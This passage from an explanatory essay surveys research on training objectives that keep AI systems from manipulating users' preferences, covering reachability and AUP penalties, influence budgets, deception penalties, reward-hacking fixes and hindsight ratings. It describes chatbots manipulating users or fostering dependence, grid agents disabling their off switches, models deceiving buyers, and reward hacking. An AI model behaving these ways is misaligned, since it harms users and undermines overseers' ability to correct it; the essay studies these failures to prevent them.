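Another of the paper's examples shows that lock-in can require the system to intervene. A robot helps someone in a cooking game. She can carry onions to the pot or finished dishes to the counter, and she comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she cares only about delivering dishes. A robot scored by those initial preferences loses reward if she starts to like onions, so it has an incentive to block her way to the pot, even when one more onion would raise the team's score. A robot scored by her current preferences has an incentive to make her like onions, because each dish needs three of them and she would have more to enjoy. It could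 keep her from the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions.

Asking people about their preferences again every few months can avoid lock-in for those who have changed in the meantime, but not for someone whom the system has kept from changing, because he will give the same answers as before.

The natural shifts reward is a better remedy, because it evaluates the system by the preferences the user would have developed without it. But it can fail to credit help that changes those preferences for the better. The man in therapy may have wanted the chatbot because he wasn't getting better by himself. If he would have gone on endorsing his unhealthy thoughts without it, the reward scores the treatment by the preferences of someone who still endorses them.

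### Giving every version a veto

The most cautious objective in the comparison, ParetoUD, avoids choosing one judge. It permits a policy only if every version of the user that the system could bring about scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every user state θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when version θ scores every step, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. The paper calls a policy that meets this condition "unambiguously desirable", hence the "UD" in the objective's name. From the permitted policies, the system picks one that is "Pareto efficient", meaning that any other permitted policy that scores higher under one version scores lower under another.

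Judging a system by preferences it did not shape works well in one example. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could encourage either choice. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

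Most of the paper's examples aren't like this. Natural Bob prefers doing nothing to conspiracy content, so his veto is enough to rule it out. A veto also stops the AI personal trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, because she objects when tired, even though she would be glad of it when energetic. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. If her later self has a veto, the assistant can't refuse as she originally asked.

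This approach runs into trouble because it requires agreement among people whose disagreement is the reason for the problem. The trouble probably gets worse as systems become more capable, because every version of a user that a system could produce has a veto, even if the system never produces it. A news app that could turn its readers into conspiracy theorists must also satisfy those hypothetical conspiracy theorists, who may prefer no news to accurate news.

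Unanimity doesn't guarantee decent methods. In another example, a man drinks less water than he means to, and ParetoUD selects a policy that makes him drink more by increasing his anxiety about dehydration. The versions of the man compare the policies' scores, and the score doesn't separately measure whether the system frightened him or gave him good reasons. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

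Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept a system that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They add that if no action passes the test, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system. That doubt seems justified for an app whose only effect is to keep people watching, but it can't be justified for every product that fails the test. People regularly help friends exercise, study or give up drinking, even though the friends don't agree at every moment. Carroll and colleagues take some hope from this, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

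### What counts as doing nothing

Several of these methods depend on a baseline, but doing nothing is not an obvious option for a feed, which has to show something. The 2022 penalty uses random items as its baseline, and these reflect the mix of content on the platform. If half the platform's videos are celebrity gossip, the preferences treated as "natural" are those a user develops while being shown a lot of gossip. In the simulation, users' preferences also drifted under the random recommender, in the opposite direction to their drift under the other recommenders.

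Whether a system appears harmful can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that after a year with a new recommender, a user's interest in gambling videos is 50 out of 100. It would have been 20 if she had never installed the app, 35 with a random feed and 60 with last year's recommender. The new recommender has therefore raised her interest by 30 points compared with no app and by 15 compared with a random feed, but lowered it by 10 compared with last year's recommender. A company that trains against last year's version would record an improvement, and might do so every year without her interest ever falling back to 20.

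Developers also have to decide when the inaction starts. If a woman has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, inaction starting today means the chatbot suddenly stops replying, which might change her more than another evening's conversation would. Compared with that, almost anything the chatbot does to keep her attached could look harmless. If the baseline starts on the day she signed up, developers can only use a model to estimate what she would want after a year without the chatbot.

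Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible advice, but training requires a number, and someone at the company has to choose the baseline used to calculate it.

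## Penalising changes the user cannot undo

A system that gains nothing by changing a user's preferences may still change them as a by-product, as Derek's assistant would. Developers could instead add a training penalty for the change itself, and make it larger the harder the change is to undo. This requires an estimate of how hard each change is to undo. But irreversibility is a poor proxy for harm. A penalty based on it alone can be larger for good teaching than for some manipulation, and the fixes proposed so far work only if someone first decides which influence is legitimate.

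### Relative reachability

Researchers first designed these penalties for physical side effects, meaning damage that a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to. A robot that gets reward only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase if the vase is on the shortest path. Designers can't list everything the robot should leave intact, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a general penalty. At each step the agent receives

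r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With a moderate β, the robot walks round the vase, because the detour costs only a few seconds. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to earn that reward.

The simplest choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This treats one broken vase like a hundred, since the agent can undo neither. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. In a world without chance events, the reachability of state y from state x is

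R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, and 0 if no route exists. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

States that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty, because the formula counts only losses.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grids. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it cannot be moved out. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path that left the box movable. With the simpler measure, it pushed the box into the corner, because any push prevented an exact return to the starting state and so received the maximum penalty.

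Two other grids tested the baseline. In one, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it, because eating it is irreversible. In the other, a vase on a belt is about to fall, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in a world where the agent never acts, so when that world was the baseline, most versions of the penalty applied for as long as the vase survived. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

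A stepwise baseline avoided both failures. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent receives only one penalty for each change.

These results are a proof of concept. The researchers chose β for each test using a hidden score of how well the agent had really behaved, which no developer would have for a person. They also calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

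### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could eventually get under goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

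penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward in training is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The idea is that a broken machine or an injured worker gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including the one the designers really had in mind. In the tests, as few as five random goals were enough.

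In five tests on small grids, the agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
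| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The successful version had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so the table mostly compares design choices. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similarly cautious behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

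The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. For a consumer chatbot, the closest equivalent is a user who is about to delete the app. A penalty on any change in what the chatbot can achieve would discourage it from persuading her to keep the app.

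### Three states of a user

No published work appears to have applied either penalty to a user's beliefs or preferences, so the application here is the author's own.

Suppose a user can be in one of three states: natural, influenced or taught. She starts in the natural state and can reach either of the others in one step. So with a discount factor of 0.9, the natural state has a reachability of 1, and the other two each have a reachability of 0.9.

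If influence is one-way, the influenced user can never reach the natural or taught state. The reachability of those states falls from 1 and 0.9 to 0, and the average loss over the three states is 0.63. If she can get back to the natural state in five steps and reach the taught state in six, their reachability falls only to 0.59 and 0.53, and the average loss is 0.26.

| Change | Loss of the natural state | Loss of the influenced state | Loss of the taught state | Penalty |
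|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way influence | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Influence that takes five steps to undo | 0.41 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Teaching she can't unlearn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Teaching that also makes her immune to the influence | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |

The penalty correctly treats one-way influence as worse than ordinary teaching. But it penalises teaching more than the influence that takes five steps to undo, because a taught user can never return to her earlier ignorance. The same is true of any influence she can undo within seven steps, or within 69 steps with the discount factor of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used in their tests. With no discount, influence that she can eventually undo incurs no penalty, however long that takes.

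The last row is worse, because a lesson that permanently protects her from a scam is penalised as much as permanently trapping her in it. Being taken in by the scam counts as one of the states she can no longer reach. Penalising gains as well as losses doesn't help. The penalties for the first three rows become 0.67, 0.29 and 0.37, in the same order.

A version of AUP based on the user's own goals would do better. Suppose developers could score from 0 to 100 how well she could achieve three things. (The numbers are invented.)

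| Goal | Without the system | After she picks up a gambling habit | After lessons in budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save money | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Keep her friends | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Hold down a job | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Average loss | | 20 | 0 |

The lessons receive no penalty if only losses count, and a penalty of 6.7 if gains count too. The gambling habit receives a penalty of 20 either way. Useful knowledge tends to help with many goals and an addiction tends to interfere with many, so this measure separates them without anyone labelling them.

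However, the table assumes that a habit reduces what the gambler can achieve. AUP measures the best an agent could do, so a gambler who could stop has lost only the money she has already spent. Similarly, Bob can still phone his sister after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, even if he no longer wants to. The measure would therefore miss many changes in what people want, which may be the changes a system has the strongest incentive to cause.

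### Charging once or at every step

The timing of a penalty can matter more than its size. In the earlier model, changing a user gave the system a reward of −100 in the first step and 100 in each later step, while honest service gave it 50 in every step. Developers could add either a single penalty of 1,000 when the system changes the user, or a penalty of 60 for each later step in which she stays changed.

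| Steps counted | Honest service | Influence, single charge of 1,000 | Influence, charge of 60 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | −200 | 260 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 820 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,800 | 1,860 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 8,800 | 3,860 |

The single penalty works only up to 24 steps, after which the accumulated gain of 50 per step outweighs it. A recurring penalty of more than 50 per step removes that advantage, so influence does not overtake honest service at any horizon. Developers could also make the single penalty grow with the horizon, but they would have to know how long the change will last and how far ahead the whole process optimises, including any later selection between product versions.

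The stepwise baseline that did best in the grids applies its penalty only once. *Learning to Undo* (2025), a more recent method for reinforcement learning in general, also penalises per action. Its reward is r − λ(1 − Φ), where Φ estimates how reversible the action is, so an irreversible action adds no further penalty at later steps. The method also uses a rollback to reverse poor moves during learning, but a person cannot be returned to an earlier state in this way.

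If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, the penalty recurs, because the user continues to differ from the person she would have been. But this baseline also brings back the problem of the vase. Suppose a health app earns a reward for helping a man to stop smoking. In the baseline he still smokes, so the app receives a penalty for every month he stays off cigarettes. It could avoid further penalties by getting him to start again.

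Applying the penalty at every step also strengthens the bias against teaching. To deter the influence that takes five steps to undo, β × 0.26 has to reach 50 per step, so β must be about 193. Teaching the user something she can't unlearn then incurs a penalty of about 64 for every step that training counts. A tutor would need a reward of more than 114 per step from an educated user to do better than one who taught her nothing and received 50.

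### Many small steps

Under the exact formula, changing a user gradually doesn't reduce the total penalty if she stays where she is whenever the system does nothing. Suppose each of ten small pushes puts the natural state one step further away. Its reachability falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and so on down to 0.35. The ten losses add up to 0.65, the same as the loss from a single large push that moves her just as far.

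The penalty's weakness is that it depends on measuring influence, and models are still poor at predicting how far a conversation has moved a particular person. If developers ignored shifts of under two points as noise, a chatbot could move a user by one point in each of sixty conversations without being penalised. An undiscounted penalty can also miss this gradual change, because each step may be reversible even if nobody would ever reverse them all.

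Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step can also miss later effects. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling it immediately is worth 250. If the agent does nothing, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although doing nothing at both steps would have led to shutdown.

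A chatbot that introduces a lonely man to an extremist forum could benefit in the same way. His views hardly change that evening, and by the time the forum has changed them, the system's later actions make no difference. The proposed fix is to simulate further ahead what happens with and without the introduction, assuming the system does nothing afterwards. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead, and Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted sum over all future steps. This requires a perfect simulator in a grid, and developers would need to predict months of the man's life with and without the forum.

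### Changes only the system can undo

Both penalties measure what the agent could still do, whereas irreversible influence depends on what the user could still do without the system. Suppose a companion chatbot could free a user from her dependence on it in five steps, but she couldn't do this alone. The penalty is 0.26 when measured by the chatbot's abilities and 0.63 when measured by hers. The second figure is the relevant one if the company closes and she can no longer use the chatbot.

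Some later work considers other agents. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by their effect on the agency of others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, let the system finish its task before anyone else acts, then add to its final reward

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the system leaves behind, V(s′) is how well another agent could expect to do from there, P(V) is the probability that V describes that agent correctly, and α₂ sets how much the system's reward depends on others. Capping V(s′) at its initial value leaves a penalty for harm but no reward for improvements. Alamdari and colleagues point out that even then, the system might do some damage and just enough good to balance it.

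A penalty applied when the system finishes suits a household robot that does its task and leaves, but it also gives the system a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy still finishes if every earlier step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. A companion chatbot that earns reward for every conversation doesn't meet the first condition, so the penalty could strengthen its incentive to keep the user talking.

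The closest published work to a penalty on influence, *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), extends this method to beliefs. It simulates a robot cooking in a kitchen that a person will use afterwards. The person can't watch the robot or see into closed cupboards. An ordinary robot puts all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard, and in one test the person, who looks only where the dishes used to be, never finds them. A robot trained with the new penalty puts everything back where the person expects it, which lowers its own score by 4 points. It also walks around a wet-floor sign that it would otherwise knock over, so the person doesn't fall.

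In the last test, a person who sees expired food in an open cupboard will eat it and fall ill. The robot closes the cupboard, which protects the person by keeping them ignorant. It had no way to speak, so it couldn't warn them that the food had expired. Still, the penalty counts only how well things turn out. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly penalise a false belief, so the robot incurs no penalty for a falsehood that never harms the person. They also wrote the person's possible plans by hand, which is much easier for a search through two cupboards than for someone's political decisions.

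Measuring reversibility by the user's abilities instead of the system's also requires deciding whether to count what the user could undo or only what they would undo. Bob could in principle give up his conspiracy theories tomorrow, so by the first standard the influence on him is easily reversible. By the second it may be permanent, because he is content as he is. A penalty based on what people would undo therefore treats any change they are happy with as irreversible, including most good ones, such as learning to love jazz.

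### Blocking the user's own growth

A penalty can also give a system an incentive to stop people from changing themselves. The agent in the sushi restaurant took away someone's dinner to preserve the starting state. Similarly, an assistant penalised for changes from a user's starting state could lose reward when she takes an evening course, because she can't undo having taken it. The assistant would earn more reward by talking her out of enrolling.

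*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) addresses a version of this problem. Its method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but that reward alone would give the agent an incentive to prevent irreversible actions by others. The method therefore uses a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and ignores any task that would have become impossible under that policy. If the woman would have taken the course without the assistant, her lost ignorance does not reduce the assistant's reward.

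This removes the reason to obstruct her, but only if the model predicts her plans correctly. If it wrongly predicts that she would have stayed at home, the assistant is penalised for a change it didn't cause and has a reason to prevent it. The repair also penalises the assistant for encouraging someone who would otherwise have stayed at home, so a system trained this way may leave people alone while they are growing but refuse to help anyone who is stuck.

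### Limits instead of charges

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes limits on influence. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for changing a user, but no reward can make a change worthwhile if a limit forbids it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties for physical tasks because a strict rule against irreversible change would stop a system from breaking eggs to make an omelette. Kanwal and Tran's limits are less strict because they allow a certain amount of influence.

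Their central constraint compares the user's preferences θₜ under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is a measure of distance and E the expected value. A policy is acceptable only if Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step. B is a budget for total influence. Since the gap counts again at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget, which solves the problem with single charges.

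Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the user can move from the baseline. This protects better against gradual influence. With δ_max at 10 points, a chatbot that moves someone one point per conversation has to stop after ten conversations, whereas a speed limit of one point per conversation would let it continue for sixty.

The formula has its own weakness, because it compares expected preferences. If developers calculate these across a population, a system that moves half its users 30 points to the left and the other half 30 points to the right leaves the average unchanged. A polarising recommender like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated could therefore escape the penalty. Calculating the difference in preferences for each user would fix much of this, but it is harder to estimate.

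On its own, the budget handles teaching no better than reachability does. A student who stays 10 points from the baseline uses up a budget of 1,000 in 100 days, even if the gap is entirely a new love of mathematics. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A system that taught like a human tutor would then use none of the budget, because the designers have already accepted that influence.

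Their other constraints draw on different ideas of what good influence is:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values. A system could satisfy it by persuading a man who wants to drink less that his drinking is fine.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the user, as she is at the end, would object to what happened. Influenced Bob would have no objection.
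- Epistemic integrity forbids increases in the expected factual error of beliefs that shape preferences. This would protect Bob, since the conspiracy theories are false, while allowing lasting lessons that are true.
- Empowerment under uncertainty asks the system to preserve the user's options when it is unsure what she wants.

The epistemic integrity constraint does the most to separate teaching from manipulation. Suppose a user gives a useless supplement a 20% chance of curing her headaches, and a chatbot raises this to 60%. If error is the square of the gap between her estimate and the truth, it rises from 0.04 to 0.36, so the constraint forbids the chatbot's policy. But the constraint doesn't cover tastes, so only the influence budget limits how much a chatbot can increase a user's appetite for celebrity gossip. Applied strictly, the epistemic integrity constraint might also forbid a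 physics teacher from starting with a simplified picture of the atom.

Empowerment is the closest of these ideas to reachability, but Kanwal and Tran don't express it as an inequality. Krakovna and colleagues explain why counting options isn't enough. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its control over the world might be unchanged, and it would receive no penalty for destroying the sushi. A system that took away a user's ability to concentrate on a book and gave her a hundred new games might look just as harmless.

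Nobody has tested these constraints in an experiment. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance, the baseline or the tolerances, and say that choosing them involves value judgements. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

### Deciding which influence is legitimate

Relative reachability counts all states equally, but it still involves such commitments because somebody has to choose which states to list. In the three-state example, teaching scored 0.33 and the influence that takes five steps to undo scored 0.26. If the designers add one state that lies one step beyond the taught state, such as having a career in science, teaching scores 0.25 and the influence scores 0.28. The order reverses because the designers have described the benefits of education in more detail, although nothing about the user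 has changed.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the original example, the order reverses once the taught state counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as the natural one. Weighting states is sensible, but a designer who sets that weight has already judged that being educated is worth more than staying the same. If the weights come from users' feedback, the system may have influenced those users.

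The other repairs require a similar judgement. Measuring a person's abilities with AUP requires a choice of goals, and the method of Alamdari and colleagues requires a choice of whose idea of doing well to use, since Bob, once influenced, would say he is doing very well. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's case and the personal trainer's the same structure, so a formula based only on that structure cannot penalise one and allow the other.

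Once someone has made that judgement, irreversibility could still help set the penalty. Developers could estimate the probability that a change is illegitimate, then multiply it by how hard the change is to undo. If they were certain about each case, the penalty would be 0 for teaching, 0.26 for the influence that takes five steps to undo, and 0.63 for one-way influence. Applying the penalty at every step would concentrate it on lasting manipulation. But it would depend heavily on whoever or whatever judges legitimacy, and Akbulut and colleagues found that their automated judge and ordinary people often disagreed about borderline cases.

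## Training signals for language models

A chatbot's developer can't observe users' beliefs or preferences, and many of a conversation's effects on a user occur after it ends. The developer has the transcript, sometimes a rating, and any data from simulations. A training signal built from these can only approximate what the developer wants, so a model may learn to score well without treating users any better.

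| Signal | What produces the score | When | How a model could score well without the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on false beliefs | A model that estimates what the listener believes | At the end of the conversation | Mislead people about facts that nobody listed |
| Penalty on bad habits | A model that checks each reply against a list | After each reply | Adopt a habit that isn't on the list |
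| Rating in hindsight | A person or model that has seen a simulated outcome | After the simulated outcome | Change what the user wants |
| Reward for the user's capability | A model that estimates how predictable the user's next words are | Before training, from existing text | Take over work that the user needs to practise |

### A penalty on false beliefs

Deception is one of the easier kinds of conduct to penalise, because a judge that knows the facts can check someone's beliefs against them. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), pairs of language models acted out four kinds of conversation. A seller invited a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over some items. One model in each pair could deceive, and the other was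 not told to suspect it.

Their measure, called belief misalignment, starts from a list of true-or-false facts, φ, such as whether the house has a garage. Another model estimates the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, b₀ and bₙ. If the speaker sends n messages, the score is

(1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

where ‖…‖ adds up the gaps between the beliefs and the facts. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. If the seller's lie raises this to 90%, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 0.4 to the total before the division by n. An honest answer that lowers it to 10% subtracts 0.4.

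The researchers compared belief misalignment with four other measures. Three counted or rated deceptive or false statements, while "deceptive regret" measured how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74 and the other three at 0.58 to 0.67. Sixty conversations are too few to be confident about the order of the top two.

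In training, a penalty on deceptive regret would discourage a seller from telling the buyer the truth about the garage, since that also changes her beliefs, whereas a penalty on belief misalignment would encourage the seller to tell her. Belief misalignment is therefore similar to Kanwal and Tran's epistemic integrity constraint, but unlike that constraint, it has been tested in an experiment.

Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually includes some safety training, had mixed effects. It lowered the small Llama 3.1 model's belief misalignment (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, but raised the large model's from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task. One explanation is that a seller gains by lying and a nutritionist seldom does.

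Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the small model on the house task using several methods, including imitation of example conversations, KTO (the method Williams and colleagues used) and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
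| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and for honesty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for honesty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their PPO model showed 77.6% less deception than the instruction-tuned model, without a significant loss of task performance. However, its task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not have caused this drop, because the task reward of the KTO model trained only for the task also fell to 0.40. Training a model to imitate filtered conversations halved belief misalignment compared with the instruction-tuned model, with almost no loss of task reward, so developers might get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

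A model could lower its score in several ways without becoming much more honest. If a seller never mentions the damp, the buyer's belief about it doesn't change and adds nothing to the score. Dividing by n, the number of messages, makes a lie count five times as much in a two-message conversation as in a ten-message one, so a seller could lower the score by adding small talk. Flattery and guilt trips don't count unless they change a belief on the list.

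The method also needs a list of relevant facts, which someone can write for a house but not for the question of whether a woman should leave her husband. Because another model estimates people's beliefs, training may favour outputs that mislead people more than that model predicts. In the experiments described earlier, models that predict belief change were inaccurate for individual people.

### Adding penalties as the model changes

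A fixed list of forbidden behaviour leaves a model free to find something else, as the booking chatbot did when a veto blocked its lies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, extend the list during training. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. They call the method Dynalize, and it gives each reply y to a conversation x the reward

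r(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, hⱼ is 1 if the reply shows bad habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of each penalty, set to 0.5.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, because training is about to reinforce those replies. It describes at most one new habit, precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply. A smaller model checks every reply against the full list of penalised habits. A habit comes off the list when none of the sampled replies shows it any more, though it can return later.

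They tested this on a model that acts as a clinical counsellor, with a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. To see whether the replies were really improving, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

Without the penalties, the reward kept rising, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. With the penalties, the rating peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last quarter. The gap was at least as large with two other judge models. About half the improvement came from one of MindEval's five criteria, whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

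Over the whole run, the method found 20 habits to penalise, though some penalties lasted only a few steps. Most are stylistic, such as asking several questions at once, overusing dashes or offering the patient a menu of options. None explicitly concerns manipulation or dependence; the closest is telling patients what they have realised before they have said so themselves.

Five of the 20 penalise unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or why a technique works. Some of these explanations were probably padding, but even penalties on style can discourage teaching that may help a patient manage without the counsellor, such as explaining why a breathing exercise helps.

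The absence of manipulation from the list is weak evidence that the model wasn't manipulating anyone. Psychologists may simply not have preferred manipulative replies. The method would also have missed dependence that builds over months, because its instructions limit it to flaws that a judge can identify from one reply and the preceding conversation. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on up to four replies in a row with a simulated patient. Reward hacking still appeared without the penalties, and the penalties again helped, but four replies are far too few to reveal dependence.

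The size of the penalty also matters. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than the 0.5 penalty still increases the total reward, and several of the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Users can judge some advice better once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction, which the chatbot can influence. For example, a shopper might give five stars because she expects to like a television, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying about the picture quality.

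They express this as two ways of valuing a conversation:

- foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation
- hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a world model that hasn't seen the conversation

U(s) is how well we can expect things to go for the user if the true state of the world is s. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. This does not raise the hindsight value, because the world model (here another language model) is not given the chatbot's persuasive messages.

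In training, a simulated shopper needs a product with a particular feature and has to ask a chatbot, which knows the features of three products. After the shopper buys one or walks away, a world model simulates what happens next. An evaluator compares conversations only after seeing this simulation. Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the world model. When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings instead, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' actual outcomes got worse.

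The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met it. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
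|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is some of the best evidence for any of these signals, because it comes from real people and measures what happened to them. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company relying on them couldn't have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on public tests for made-up facts, although its sycophancy score barely changed. However, the shopping task was artificial, because participants chose from a few fixed questions, got answers written in advance, and didn't need the television.

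This test would miss some influence. People who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. A chatbot can also steer users towards choices for which the world model's forecasts are too optimistic, even though it can't improve those forecasts through persuasion. If the world model overestimates the benefits of supplements, recommending them earns a higher rating.

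A harder problem is that a manipulated person may approve in hindsight. Liang and colleagues keep the user's preferences fixed in their definitions. That is reasonable for someone who wants an 8K television both before and after the conversation, but it doesn't cover Bob, whose preferences change. If a chatbot turns him into a conspiracy theorist and then asks for his rating, he will be delighted with the result, and training on hindsight ratings will reward the chatbot for manipulating him. The "final reward" in the comparison of eight objectives had the same problem.

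Developers could have the evaluator apply the preferences Bob had before the conversation. His later approval would then not count, but the problems of judging people by their initial preferences would return, including lock-in and the unhappy poet. Evaluating in hindsight also removes some of MONA's protection, which depends on approval that ignores what an action led to. Hindsight evaluation seems best suited to advice about facts the user can eventually check, such as whether a product does what the seller claimed.

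### Rewarding what the user can do

Developers could reward a system for leaving people better able to get what they want, instead of penalising bad influence. Researchers measure this as empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. One advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require knowing the person's goals.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a programming assistant that suggests the next piece of code. They measure the programmer's empowerment as the mutual information between her next piece of text, a, and the later program, p, given the text so far, t. This is how much knowing a tells you about p. Because it is hard to calculate, they use an upper limit:

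I(a; p | t) ≤ H(a | t) ≈ −log π(a | t)

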